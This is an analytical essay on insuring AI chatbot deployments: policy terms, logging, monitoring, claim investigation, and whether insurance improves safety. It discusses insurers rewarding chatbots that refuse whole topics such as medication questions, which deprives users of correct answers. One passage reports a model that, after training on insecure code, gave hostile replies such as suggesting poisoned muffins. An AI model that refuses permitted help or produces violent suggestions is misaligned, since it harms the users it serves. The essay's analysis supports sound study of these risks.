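Such promises may be becoming more common. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites research by the broker Willis that professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to using explicit warranties or absolute exclusions during 2025. A warranty in an insurance contract is normally a promise by the policyholder, who can lose cover by breaking it.

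Insurers can also demand the wrong safeguards. Erin Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. She has a commercial interest in the subject, but her point holds for harmful conversations, because stronger passwords don't stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

A deployer can also technically meet a condition that requires a filter by installing one and setting it to block almost nothing. The policy could instead require the filter to catch, say, 95% of a secret set of crisis messages while wrongly blocking no more than 2% of ordinary ones. Even then, the deployer may concentrate on whatever the insurer measures. A companion app that gets a discount for its suicide filter might spend less on spotting delusions. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes how Holmström's work moved from simple pay for performance to a similar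 problem, that of employees with several tasks.

### Changes, known defects and logs

A condition set at the start of the year is of little use if the deployer replaces the chatbot in March. The policy can require notice and a new test after major changes, such as a new model or system prompt, but a deployer may honestly misjudge which changes matter. For example, Sellers's *When chatbots go off-script* describes researchers who gave a model extra training on a modest set of insecure code. The model then gave hostile and violent replies on unrelated subjects, including a suggestion to serve poisoned muffins to an unwanted husband.

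Retesting everything after every edit would cost too much. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, concludes the same about drug and medical companies, which already have formal procedures for changing software. A shop that had to run 3,000 test conversations whenever it edited its chatbot's prompt would probably stop improving the bot or stop reporting the edits.

The policy could require a short test after small changes and a full test after large ones. If the rate of false statements has jumped from 0.2% to 2%, a test of 200 conversations has a 98% chance of producing at least one. It can't reliably detect a doubling to 0.4%.

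The deployer's own staff may run these tests. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists internal testing before a release among that standard's requirements for changes that need formal approval. This lets the deployer decide what counts as a major change and split one into several minor ones. The insurer should also compare each version with the one it originally priced. If a policy required notice only when the failure rate rose by more than 10% from the previous version, a deployer could release a new version every month with a failure rate 9% higher than the last, and the rate would almost triple in a year without the insurer being notified.

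Another common term excludes defects that the policyholder knew about. Shavell would expect insurers to exclude negligence that the policyholder can easily control, such as a deliberate decision to ignore a safety rule, because avoiding it costs the policyholder less than insuring it. The exclusion seems fair if an employee reported an error on the shop's returns page and nobody corrected it for two months.

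But every chatbot has known defects in a looser sense. The shop's test found six false statements in 3,000 conversations, so the shop knows that its bot sometimes misleads customers. Excluding everything in the test report would remove most of the cover and reward deployers for not looking for defects. The exclusion would work better if it applied only to a specific defect that the deployer had recorded and could have fixed within, say, 14 days. Defects that the deployer had reported and was working on would stay covered.

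The insurer will need logs to apply any of these terms. A requirement from HITRUST, an organization that certifies information security, shows what a duty to keep logs might include:

- the exact input and output;
- the date and time;
- the user account and where the request came from;
- the version of the model.

The policy should define "input" to include the system prompt and any page the chatbot retrieved, as well as the user's question. A common log format would help. Voting on ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) closed in February 2026.

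A deployer can evade the duty by deleting logs after 30 days, long before most lawsuits are filed. The policy should set a minimum period for keeping them. It could also raise the retention, the part of a loss the deployer pays itself, perhaps from $25,000 to $100,000 when the deployer can't produce the relevant logs. That would discourage deletion without leaving the injured person with nothing.

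### Watching the chatbot during the year

Trout and colleagues recommend frequent audits at first, spaced far enough apart for the policyholder to fix any problems found in one audit before the next. Later, they would like developers and cloud companies to send insurers telemetry automatically, similar to how some vehicle insurers collect driving data. But the most useful signals about a chatbot's conversations can all be misleading.

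| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | Growing exposure | It misses a shift to longer or more intimate conversations |
| Whether the developer's filter is on | A deployer that has switched it off | The deployer may have a better filter of its own |
| Share of requests blocked | A sudden change in users or settings | It falls if users behave better, and also if someone loosens the filter |
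| Topics of replies | A customer-service bot that has started giving financial advice | A classifier may sort the replies badly |
| Repeated tests | A change in the rate of bad replies | The deployer may tune the bot to familiar questions |

No single signal is enough to show that a policyholder has weakened its safeguards, but some combinations are informative. For example, if a companion app blocks half as many replies as before and also scores worse on a new set of secret test messages, someone has probably loosened its filter.

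Developers already hold much of this data, so getting it from them would spare small deployers work and make the figures harder to fake. However, a developer's records show what its model sent to a deployer, but not whether the deployer's own filter then changed the reply. The developer may also be a defendant in the same lawsuit, and would then be supplying evidence about its own fault.

The insurer would learn more by reading the conversations themselves, but users would lose privacy. Someone who tells a companion app about an abusive partner hasn't agreed to tell an insurance company. Removing names does little to hide the identity of a user who has shared personal details for eight months, and users who learned that outsiders were reading might stop mentioning suicide.

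Sharing transcripts can also cause the lawsuits that the policy is supposed to cover. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* cites the insurer Coalition's finding that 5% of web privacy claims involved chatbots. These claims alleged that chatbot providers had intercepted customers' conversations. Coalition analyzed fewer than 200 cyber claims, so at most ten involved chatbots, but an insurer that collected intimate transcripts would risk more claims of this kind.

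For a companion app, the insurer should normally receive only aggregate figures. A reviewer could check a sample of conversations on the company's own systems, with users' consent, and report only error rates. The insurer would ask for a full transcript only after a claim.

### Investigating a claim

Suppose the financial planning firm's client complains about the chatbot's wrong answer on her retirement account. The firm will want to correct the bot at once, but it should first save the logs, the retrieved page and the filter settings. The firm may lose the best evidence if it fixes the page before copying it.

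An investigator can then rerun the client's question while changing one part of the system at a time. Trout and colleagues suggest running the prompt on the developer's model alone, then checking the retrieved documents and whether the system prompt put unreasonable pressure on the model. The results below are invented.

| Version tested | Wrong answers in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 4 |
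| Model with the firm's system prompt | 6 |
| Full system, with a corrected page | 2 |
| Full system, with the original page | 120 |

These results suggest that the page caused the error, so the main fault lies in the firm's deployment. The insurer would then check whether the advice fell within the policy's insured services, whether anyone at the firm already knew the page was unclear, and whether the firm had kept its promises about reviewing documents. If nothing in the policy removes cover, the insurer should pay the part of the claim above the retention, even if the policy excludes failures in the developer's model.

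Often the results will be less clear. If the model alone had been wrong 60 times, both the model and the page would have contributed. The policy should specify whether it covers mixed causes, or the two sides will argue about it with the client's $30,000 at stake.

Because a chatbot's outputs vary randomly, an investigator may fail to reproduce a harmful reply that it did give. If the chatbot gives that reply once in 10,000 attempts, 200 reruns have only a 2% chance of reproducing it. The investigator would need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to compare two versions of the system. The original log is therefore better evidence than the reruns of what the chatbot said.

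The model may also no longer be available for testing. IntuitionLabs describes developers retiring, renaming and replacing models on cycles of months, while a lawsuit can take years. An investigator can learn little about the old model by testing its replacement. The policy could require the firm to report a serious complaint within a few days, so that an independent investigator could run the tests while the old model was still available. Developers could also keep retired versions for investigators, though an insurance contract between a deployer and its insurer can't require them to.

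A companion app is harder still, because replaying a saved history tests only the next reply, not the months of conversation that led to it. Trout and colleagues discuss looking for causes in the model's internal activity, but expect this to be impractical in the near term. They acknowledge that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation. For the shop's $800 refund, an adjuster would only read the transcript.

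### When the developer controls the behavior

Moral hazard theory usually assumes that the insured company controls how much care is taken to prevent losses. A deployer controls only part of this, because the developer trains the model and decides when to update it. After a loss, each can blame the other. Rosanes notes that a developer may answer a deployer's complaint by saying that the deployer configured the system badly.

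A retention can therefore punish the wrong company. If a developer's update makes the shop's bot invent refunds, charging the shop $25,000 per claim won't improve the developer's testing. By Holmstrom's reasoning, a penalty should depend on how strongly the evidence suggests that the policyholder was careless. The shop could not have prevented the update, but it could have tested the new version and switched back. A sensible condition would give the shop perhaps three days after a warning to do so, and would excuse it if the developer offered no older version.

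Excluding upstream failures spares the insurer the loss but gives the developer no reason to prevent such failures. The insurer could instead pay the shop and take over its right to recover money from the developer. But the insurer would normally be bound by the shop's contract, including its $6,000 cap on the developer's liability. Insurance can influence how a model is trained more directly when the company that develops the model also deploys it and buys the policy.

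### What a premium discount can change

For other deployers, a discount can influence the choices they do control if it is large enough. On a flat premium of $60,000, the 25% discount that some cyber insurers offer would save $15,000, less than the safeguard's $20,000 cost. The nuclear insurers' 40% discount would save $24,000, enough to cover it.

Discounts can influence which model a shop chooses. If another model cost the shop $4,000 more a year but halved its false statements, its ordinary claims would fall from $24,000 to $12,000, and the insurer could easily offer a discount that more than covered the extra cost. A discount can also pay for better filters or a person on duty at night. Often the cheapest change is to limit what the bot discusses. The shop could have its bot refuse questions about car seats and send parents to the manual. If the bot reliably refused, this would remove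 a scenario that adds at least $4,000 a year to the expected loss.

A premium discount is much less effective at getting companies to remove features that earn money. Suppose constant flattery and long-term memory bring a companion app $2 million a year in subscriptions, and removing them would cut its expected claims from $500,000 to $250,000. Even if the insurer took the full $250,000 off the premium, the company would keep the features.

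One shop's discount will not change how a developer trains its model, since the shop pays that developer only $6,000 a year. An insurer with 1,000 such shops could publish a different rate for each model, as car insurers do for each make of car, and put $6 million of annual business at stake. That might influence a developer, though it is a small sum for the largest ones. The published rates would also encourage all 1,000 shops to move to the model with the lowest rate, where a single bad update could affect them all.

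## Whether insurance would make chatbots safer

A premium discount can persuade a shop to buy a better filter for its chatbot, but some supporters of AI insurance hope for much broader safety improvements. They point to anesthesia, electrical wiring, cars and nuclear power, where insurers worked on safety and accidents became rarer, and expect something similar for AI. For that to happen, insurers would have to prevent more harm than insurance causes by making companies less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this a "net regulatory effect". Both sides of the debate accept that insurance sometimes has this effect, but they disagree about how often.

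### Insurers as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators that set standards and to courts that verify harm. An insurer can inspect a business, refuse to cover it until it fixes a hazard, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers, for example, lobbied for compulsory airbags.

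Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it saves money on every claim it prevents, so it has a reason to want fewer accidents. Lower losses also let it cut prices and take customers from rivals.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz make the case against relying on insurance to reduce harm in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Critics cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business, failed to work together, or merely had policyholders fill in checklists. Two difficulties are especially serious for chatbots. Insurers have few claims from which to learn what works, and their rivals can copy what they do learn. Suppose an insurer spends $500,000 finding out which crisis filter works best and then requires its customers to use it. Other insurers can require the same filter without paying for the research. The first insurer could keep the result secret, but then fewer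 chatbots would get the filter.

Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that a retention is really an absence of insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds this misleading, because even a small deductible can have an outsized effect on behavior. But Abraham and Schwarcz have a point when the comparison is with no insurance at all. A retention leaves a shop with a reason to prevent false refund promises, but the shop would have at least as much reason without a policy.

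The same paper tries to settle the argument by examining where lawsuits and competition fail to give companies good incentives, since an insurer can only correct incentives that are already poor. (Its author, Cristian Trout, also led the report by Trout and colleagues. His employer, AIUC, did not fund the paper.) The paper finds little room for improvement where small accidents hurt a product's own customers, such as when an AI model's faulty advice causes a consumer minor harm. The shop's bot fits this description. Customers who don't get a promised refund complain and buy elsewhere, so the shop already has a reason to fix the bot.

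According to the paper, insurance has the most scope to improve safety in catastrophes that cost over $100 million and hurt outsiders. A $5 million death claim against a companion app is far below that, and the paper sets aside accidents that are both small and rare. Its reasoning still suggests that insurers would have more to correct at a companion app than at a shop. Users can't easily see how safe the app is, so competition does little to reward safety, and a startup may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes.

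Insurers may not try to make chatbots safer. They generally work much harder on safety with large commercial customers than with small ones, because inspecting and advising a small business can cost more than it saves. An insurer that provides serious safety services can also become liable for them. For example, an insurer that approved a companion app's suicide filter could be sued if the filter failed.

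### Anesthesia, wiring, cars and reactors

Anesthesia is the most impressive precedent in the report by Trout and colleagues. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling files of closed claims. Researchers looked for common causes and published better practices, and anesthesiologists who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

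Hospitals also got better monitors, drugs and training in those years, and there was no group of anesthesiologists outside the project to compare against. Trout and colleagues report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%, but that share can fall even if the number of severe injuries doesn't. If 56 of 100 claims were severe and patients then filed 75 more claims over minor injuries, the severe share would drop to 32%.

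The pooled files probably helped, because they let researchers see failures that were rare at any one hospital. Chatbot insurers could pool transcripts in the same way. But a lesson about one model's behavior may not apply to its replacement, whereas a lesson about anesthesia from 1985 was still useful in 1995 because human bodies hadn't changed.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was then a new fire hazard. In 1995, the laboratory studied a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. It issued a standard for the device in 1996, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999. According to Trout and colleagues, home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

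That is a fall of 27%, but these totals don't show how much of it came from the device. A fair test would compare similar homes with and without it. Insurers also no longer fund the laboratory, and builders install the device because the code requires it. Insurers deserve credit for starting a laboratory that outlasted their support, but that doesn't show that insurance policies prevented the fires.

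Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. Trout and colleagues report a 27% lower risk of serious injury or death in rollovers for 2010–2016 models than for 1995–1999 models, and plausibly attribute much of this to design changes prompted by the ratings. They also say the institute contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but insurers founded it only after the Second World War, and better roads, seat belts and drunk-driving laws also helped.

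The stronger evidence for car safety ratings comes from studies that compare them with deaths in real crashes. Chatbot insurers have no equivalent studies. The ratings also work largely through buyers, who can avoid a badly rated car whatever their insurance costs. Car insurance may make drivers less careful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of this. Insurers' research could therefore have made cars safer while their policies made driving more dangerous.

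Nuclear power is the hardest precedent to interpret. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators already had liability insurance from an insurer that inspected plants. After the accident, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents, such as partial core melts, then declined sharply.

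The operators also feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, and a federal regulator could revoke their licenses. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives fired by leaking damaging information to that regulator. With so few serious accidents, it is hard to say how much the mutual added to safety. Their shared fear also gave operators a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts began to come out, and other operators pressed the two sides to settle.

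One study of drivers separates the effect of an insurer's monitoring program from differences in who joins it. Some American car insurers offer a possible discount to drivers who agree to be monitored. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, so a simple comparison would have overstated the benefit of monitoring. But those who accepted also became 30% safer once they were monitored. This is good evidence for monitoring but not for insurance itself, because all drivers in the comparison had insurance.

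### What cyber insurance has achieved

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison, because the risk changes quickly and insurers began with little data. Their early prices often gave companies little reason to improve their security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) found pricing methods ranging from a flat rate to formulas that accounted for a company's security practices. Insurers have since begun to scan customers' systems during the policy year and to require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

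Trout and colleagues argue that this work prevents losses. They compare loss ratios (claims and related defense costs divided by premiums) at the 20 largest American cyber insurers. The quartile with the lowest ratios did much better than the market in every year shown. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues conclude that accurate pricing alone can't explain these differences.

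Much of the gap could be luck. Each quartile contains only five insurers, and the chart appears to sort them by their results each year, so the best five would beat the market every year even if all 20 insurers were identical. Suppose each has an expected loss ratio of 60%, and chance moves its yearly result with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best five would then average about 36% and the worst five about 84%, a gap of about 49 points. In a year when large, erratic claims raised the standard deviation to 30 points, the gap would be about 73 points.

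An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. If two insurers each pay $6 million in claims, but one collects $10 million in premiums and the other $15 million, their loss ratios are 60% and 40%, even though their customers suffered the same losses.

Results for the same insurers over several years would be more convincing. Trout and colleagues name two insurers, Corvus and Beazley, that report low loss ratios and give customers extensive help. But the low ratios may also come from choosing safer customers. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from the broker Gallagher Re that better selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%.

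The other main evidence is a survey of German businesses. Trout and colleagues report that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They cite a report by Allianz Commercial, which sells cyber insurance. If insured and uninsured businesses had been alike at the start, these figures would mean that insurance had cut the insured businesses' losses by about half by the end of that period.

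An insurer could produce the same figures just by turning away careless companies. In an invented example, half of an insurer's customers are careful and lose an average of $10,000 a year, while the other half are careless and lose $100,000, so the overall average is $55,000. Over four years, every company's losses rise by 250%, to $35,000 for careful companies and $350,000 for careless ones. Over the same period, the insurer turns away enough careless companies to cut their share of its customers from 50% to about 19%. Its customers' average loss is then about $94,000, only about 70% more than at the start, even though insurance made no company safer.

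Higher retentions could also reduce the reported increase if the survey counted only what insurers paid. A before-and-after comparison with similar uninsured companies would also help here.

There is also evidence that cyber insurance can make safety worse. After a breach, a policyholder calls the insurer's hotline, and a lawyer from an approved list brings in technical investigators. Because the lawyer directs the investigation, the company can try to keep the findings confidential. Trout and colleagues cite *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) as evidence that companies bury such findings. Burying them may save the insurer money but leave other companies open to the same attack.

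The same could happen after a suicide if an investigator found that a companion app's filter misses a common way of hinting at self-harm. The company's lawyer would want to keep that finding from the family, but every other company using the same filter would need to know about it.

Chatbot insurers have one advantage over cyber insurers. Cyber insurance can encourage crime because thieves expect insured companies to pay larger ransoms, whereas a distressed teenager doesn't choose a companion app because it is insured. Evidence that cyber insurers have struggled to reduce crime therefore doesn't show that chatbot insurers would fail to reduce harm, though they would face the same temptation to hide what went wrong.

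### A simulated market for AI insurance

With so little real evidence, researchers have tried simulation. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 companies over 300 days. A language model made each company's decisions about using AI and buying insurance, choosing among four AI vendors and four private insurers. To generate losses, the researchers had an AI agent do office tasks, such as drafting emails and cleaning up files, and used fixed rules to convert its failures into dollar amounts.

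They ran the market three times with insurance and three times without, using matching random starting points.

| Average at the end | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |
| AI losses that companies bore themselves | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

The simulation doesn't test whether insurance makes AI safer. Yuan and colleagues gave both versions of the market the same underlying risks and held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so a company could not become careless once insured, nor could its insurer make it more careful.

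Some of the results follow almost directly from the setup. If companies face the same risks and an insurer covers part of their losses, fewer of them will run out of money. The gain in capital depends on how much the researchers assumed companies would earn from AI. Insurance payments only transfer money, and companies paid $7.8 million in premiums but received $4.7 million in claims. The extra $2.1 million therefore has to come from companies that stayed in business or used more AI. If the vendors' products had been worth less or the premiums had been higher, the gain could have shrunk or disappeared.

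But total AI losses were 68% higher in the insured market, if the published totals cover the same kinds of loss. They came to $7.78 million ($4.7 million paid by insurers and $3.08 million borne by companies), compared with $4.64 million in the uninsured market. This is probably because companies with access to insurance adopted AI much sooner. Their adoption rate averaged 26 to 30 percentage points higher over the whole period, a much wider gap than at the end.

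Something similar could happen with chatbots. If insurance encouraged 30% more companies to deploy companion apps and made each app 10% safer, total harm would still rise by 17%. The extra apps might also do some good, but the simulation couldn't account for this because it included companies' money but not their users.

### Fewer claims without less harm

An insurer saves money when claims fall. Only a small fraction of harms become claims, so claims can easily fall without fewer people getting hurt.

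| Change | Effect on claims | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model that makes half as many false statements | Fall | Falls |
| A warning that answers may be wrong | Fall | Falls only if users check the answers |
| A clause that sends disputes to private arbitration | Fall | Little or none |
| Refusing all questions about medication | Fall | Fewer people get bad advice, but more go without good advice |
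| Banning users who mention suicide | Fall | May rise if they move to a worse chatbot |

Legal defenses can also remove the financial reason to improve a chatbot. In an earlier example, a better model cost the shop $4,000 more a year and saved $12,000 by halving its ordinary claims. Suppose the shop first adds a warning and an arbitration clause, which cut those claims from $24,000 to $6,000. The better model would then save only $3,000, less than the extra $4,000 it costs. The shop would keep the old model, and its customers would get 4,000 false statements a year instead of 2,000.

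Insurers in another field have given this kind of advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research by Shauhin Talesh on insurance against employees' discrimination claims. He found that insurers mainly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits rather than on creating a healthy workplace.

Insurers have a reason to favor refusals, because people don't sue over good answers they never received. Suppose a clinic's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about medication a year and gets 100 wrong, and those errors lead to one $50,000 claim. Refusing every such question would save the insurer $50,000, but it would also deprive patients of 99,900 correct answers, some of which might have prevented a dangerous dose.

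A companion app could do even more harm by rejecting the users most likely to lead to a claim. Suppose 1,000 users with a history of depression pay $120 a year each and account for $400,000 of the app's $500,000 in expected claims. If the premium fell by the full $400,000, the app would gain $280,000 by banning them. Some would be better off without it, but others would move to an uninsured app with no crisis filter, and the insurer would record fewer claims even if those users came to more harm.

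To discourage needless refusals, an insurer can base discounts on tests that count them as well as harmful replies. But reducing needless refusals would save the insurer no money, so a rival that rewarded only lower claims could undercut it. Clearer and stricter liability would do more to make chatbots safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers have more reason to prevent harm when they have less room to fight claims on legal grounds. Even under strict liability, though, insurers could dispute what caused a suicide, and the stricter rules would do nothing for people who never sue.

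### Companies that insurance may not reach

The largest developers can pay most ordinary claims themselves. A developer that does so still has the full financial incentive to prevent them, but no outside insurer checks its work. If it buys insurance only for losses above, say, $100 million, the insurer will care about a defect that affects thousands of users but have little interest in one that causes a single death.

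A startup with few assets can lose only what it owns. If a companion-app company has $200,000 and a 10% chance each year of a $5 million claim, going without insurance costs it $20,000 a year on average, while full cover would cost at least $500,000. The company has no financial reason to buy that cover unless an investor or a law requires it. Founders who underestimate their risks will be even less interested.

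Companies are most likely to buy insurance voluntarily if they have enough money to lose but could not comfortably bear the loss. These may well be the companies that already take the most care.

### Compulsory cover, shared data and legal protection

A law could require companion apps to carry, say, $5 million of insurance. The argument for such a law is that some companies can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. The paper's own proposal for AI is narrow and differs from a mandate for companion apps. It would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer or a mutual, and would bar each of them from using a captive insurer of its own.

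The strongest objection to such a mandate is that every app maker would look for the insurer that asked the fewest questions. Even in the simulated market, companies chose about 51% of the quotes at or below the median premium but only 3% of those above it. An insurer that charged more to pay for careful testing would lose business. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers and oversight bodies could press insurers to set minimum requirements. But a regulator that knew which requirements made companion apps safer could impose them on app makers directly.

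Compulsory insurance would still compensate injured people if a startup went bankrupt. That may be reason enough to require it, even if it doesn't make the app safer.

The history of anesthesia gives better support for sharing data. Cyber insurers were slow to share theirs, and several large ones formed a joint data company only in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers will find sharing easier, because information such as a chatbot's hallucination rate can't help hackers or identify customers. They also expect that governments will have to compel some disclosure, since few developers will volunteer their near misses.

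The main objection is that the least sensitive data is also the least useful. Other companies can learn almost nothing about how to prevent dangerous replies from a rate of 12 per million conversations. The anesthesia files were valuable because researchers could read what had happened to each patient. The chatbot equivalent is the transcript, and a suicidal user's transcript is extremely private. As a compromise, investigators could write an invented conversation that triggers the same failure and share it with other insurers as a test. That would protect the user, but it might lose whatever was distinctive about months of real conversation.

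A third proposal would give certified companies some protection in court, for example by making certification a legal defense against a negligence claim. Under a milder version, governments would license independent bodies to test AI products, and a court would presume that a company whose product passed had taken proper care. A government could revoke a body's license if its tests were poor. Companies would know what they had to do, and insurers would find claims easier to predict.

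But this protection would lower premiums even if certification did nothing for safety. Suppose a certificate defeated 60% of the claims against a companion app that would otherwise succeed. Leaving legal costs aside, the app's expected loss would fall from $500,000 to $200,000 without any change in what it said to users. Injured people would bear the other $300,000. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that a law could lock in a standard that has little to do with risk, and they oppose blanket immunity for certified companies. For companion apps, even a presumption seems premature, since the published AIUC-1 requirements don't mention suicide or children.

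Of the three proposals, sharing data would do the least damage if it failed. It would cost money and create some privacy risk, but companies would still be liable for the harm they caused.

### Evidence that would show a real effect

A trial could test whether insurance makes chatbots safer. Suppose an insurer has 200 shops waiting for cover and draws lots to decide which 100 start in January and which in July. An independent tester sends each shop's bot 1,000 secret conversations just before January and another 1,000 in June. The draw would make careful shops about equally common in both groups. Developers' updates would also affect both groups at about the same time.

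At a false-statement rate of 0.2%, each group's bots would make about 200 false statements per round of tests. If the January group's total fell to 100 by June while the other group's stayed near 200, the difference would be unlikely to be luck. The analysis would have to allow for bots that share a model. The tester should also count needless refusals.

Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that insurance caused it, because the insurer might also have tested the bots and advised the shops. A third group of shops could get the same tests and advice without a policy. If that group's bots improved just as much, a trade association could provide the tests and advice without selling insurance.

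Deaths are far too rare to measure this way. For companion apps, the tester would have to run long simulated conversations with users in crisis and count the dangerous replies. The researchers should also follow up with users the apps had banned to find out where they went.

Insurers may not want to pay for a trial that could show their product has no effect on safety, so a regulator or a university might have to run it. A new insurance mandate could provide similar evidence. Comparing states with and without a mandate probably wouldn't show its effect, because an app that improved its filter because of a California mandate would likely use the same filter in Ohio. A mandate that applied only to apps with more than 100,000 users would be more informative, since researchers could compare apps just above and just below that threshold, before and after the law took effect.
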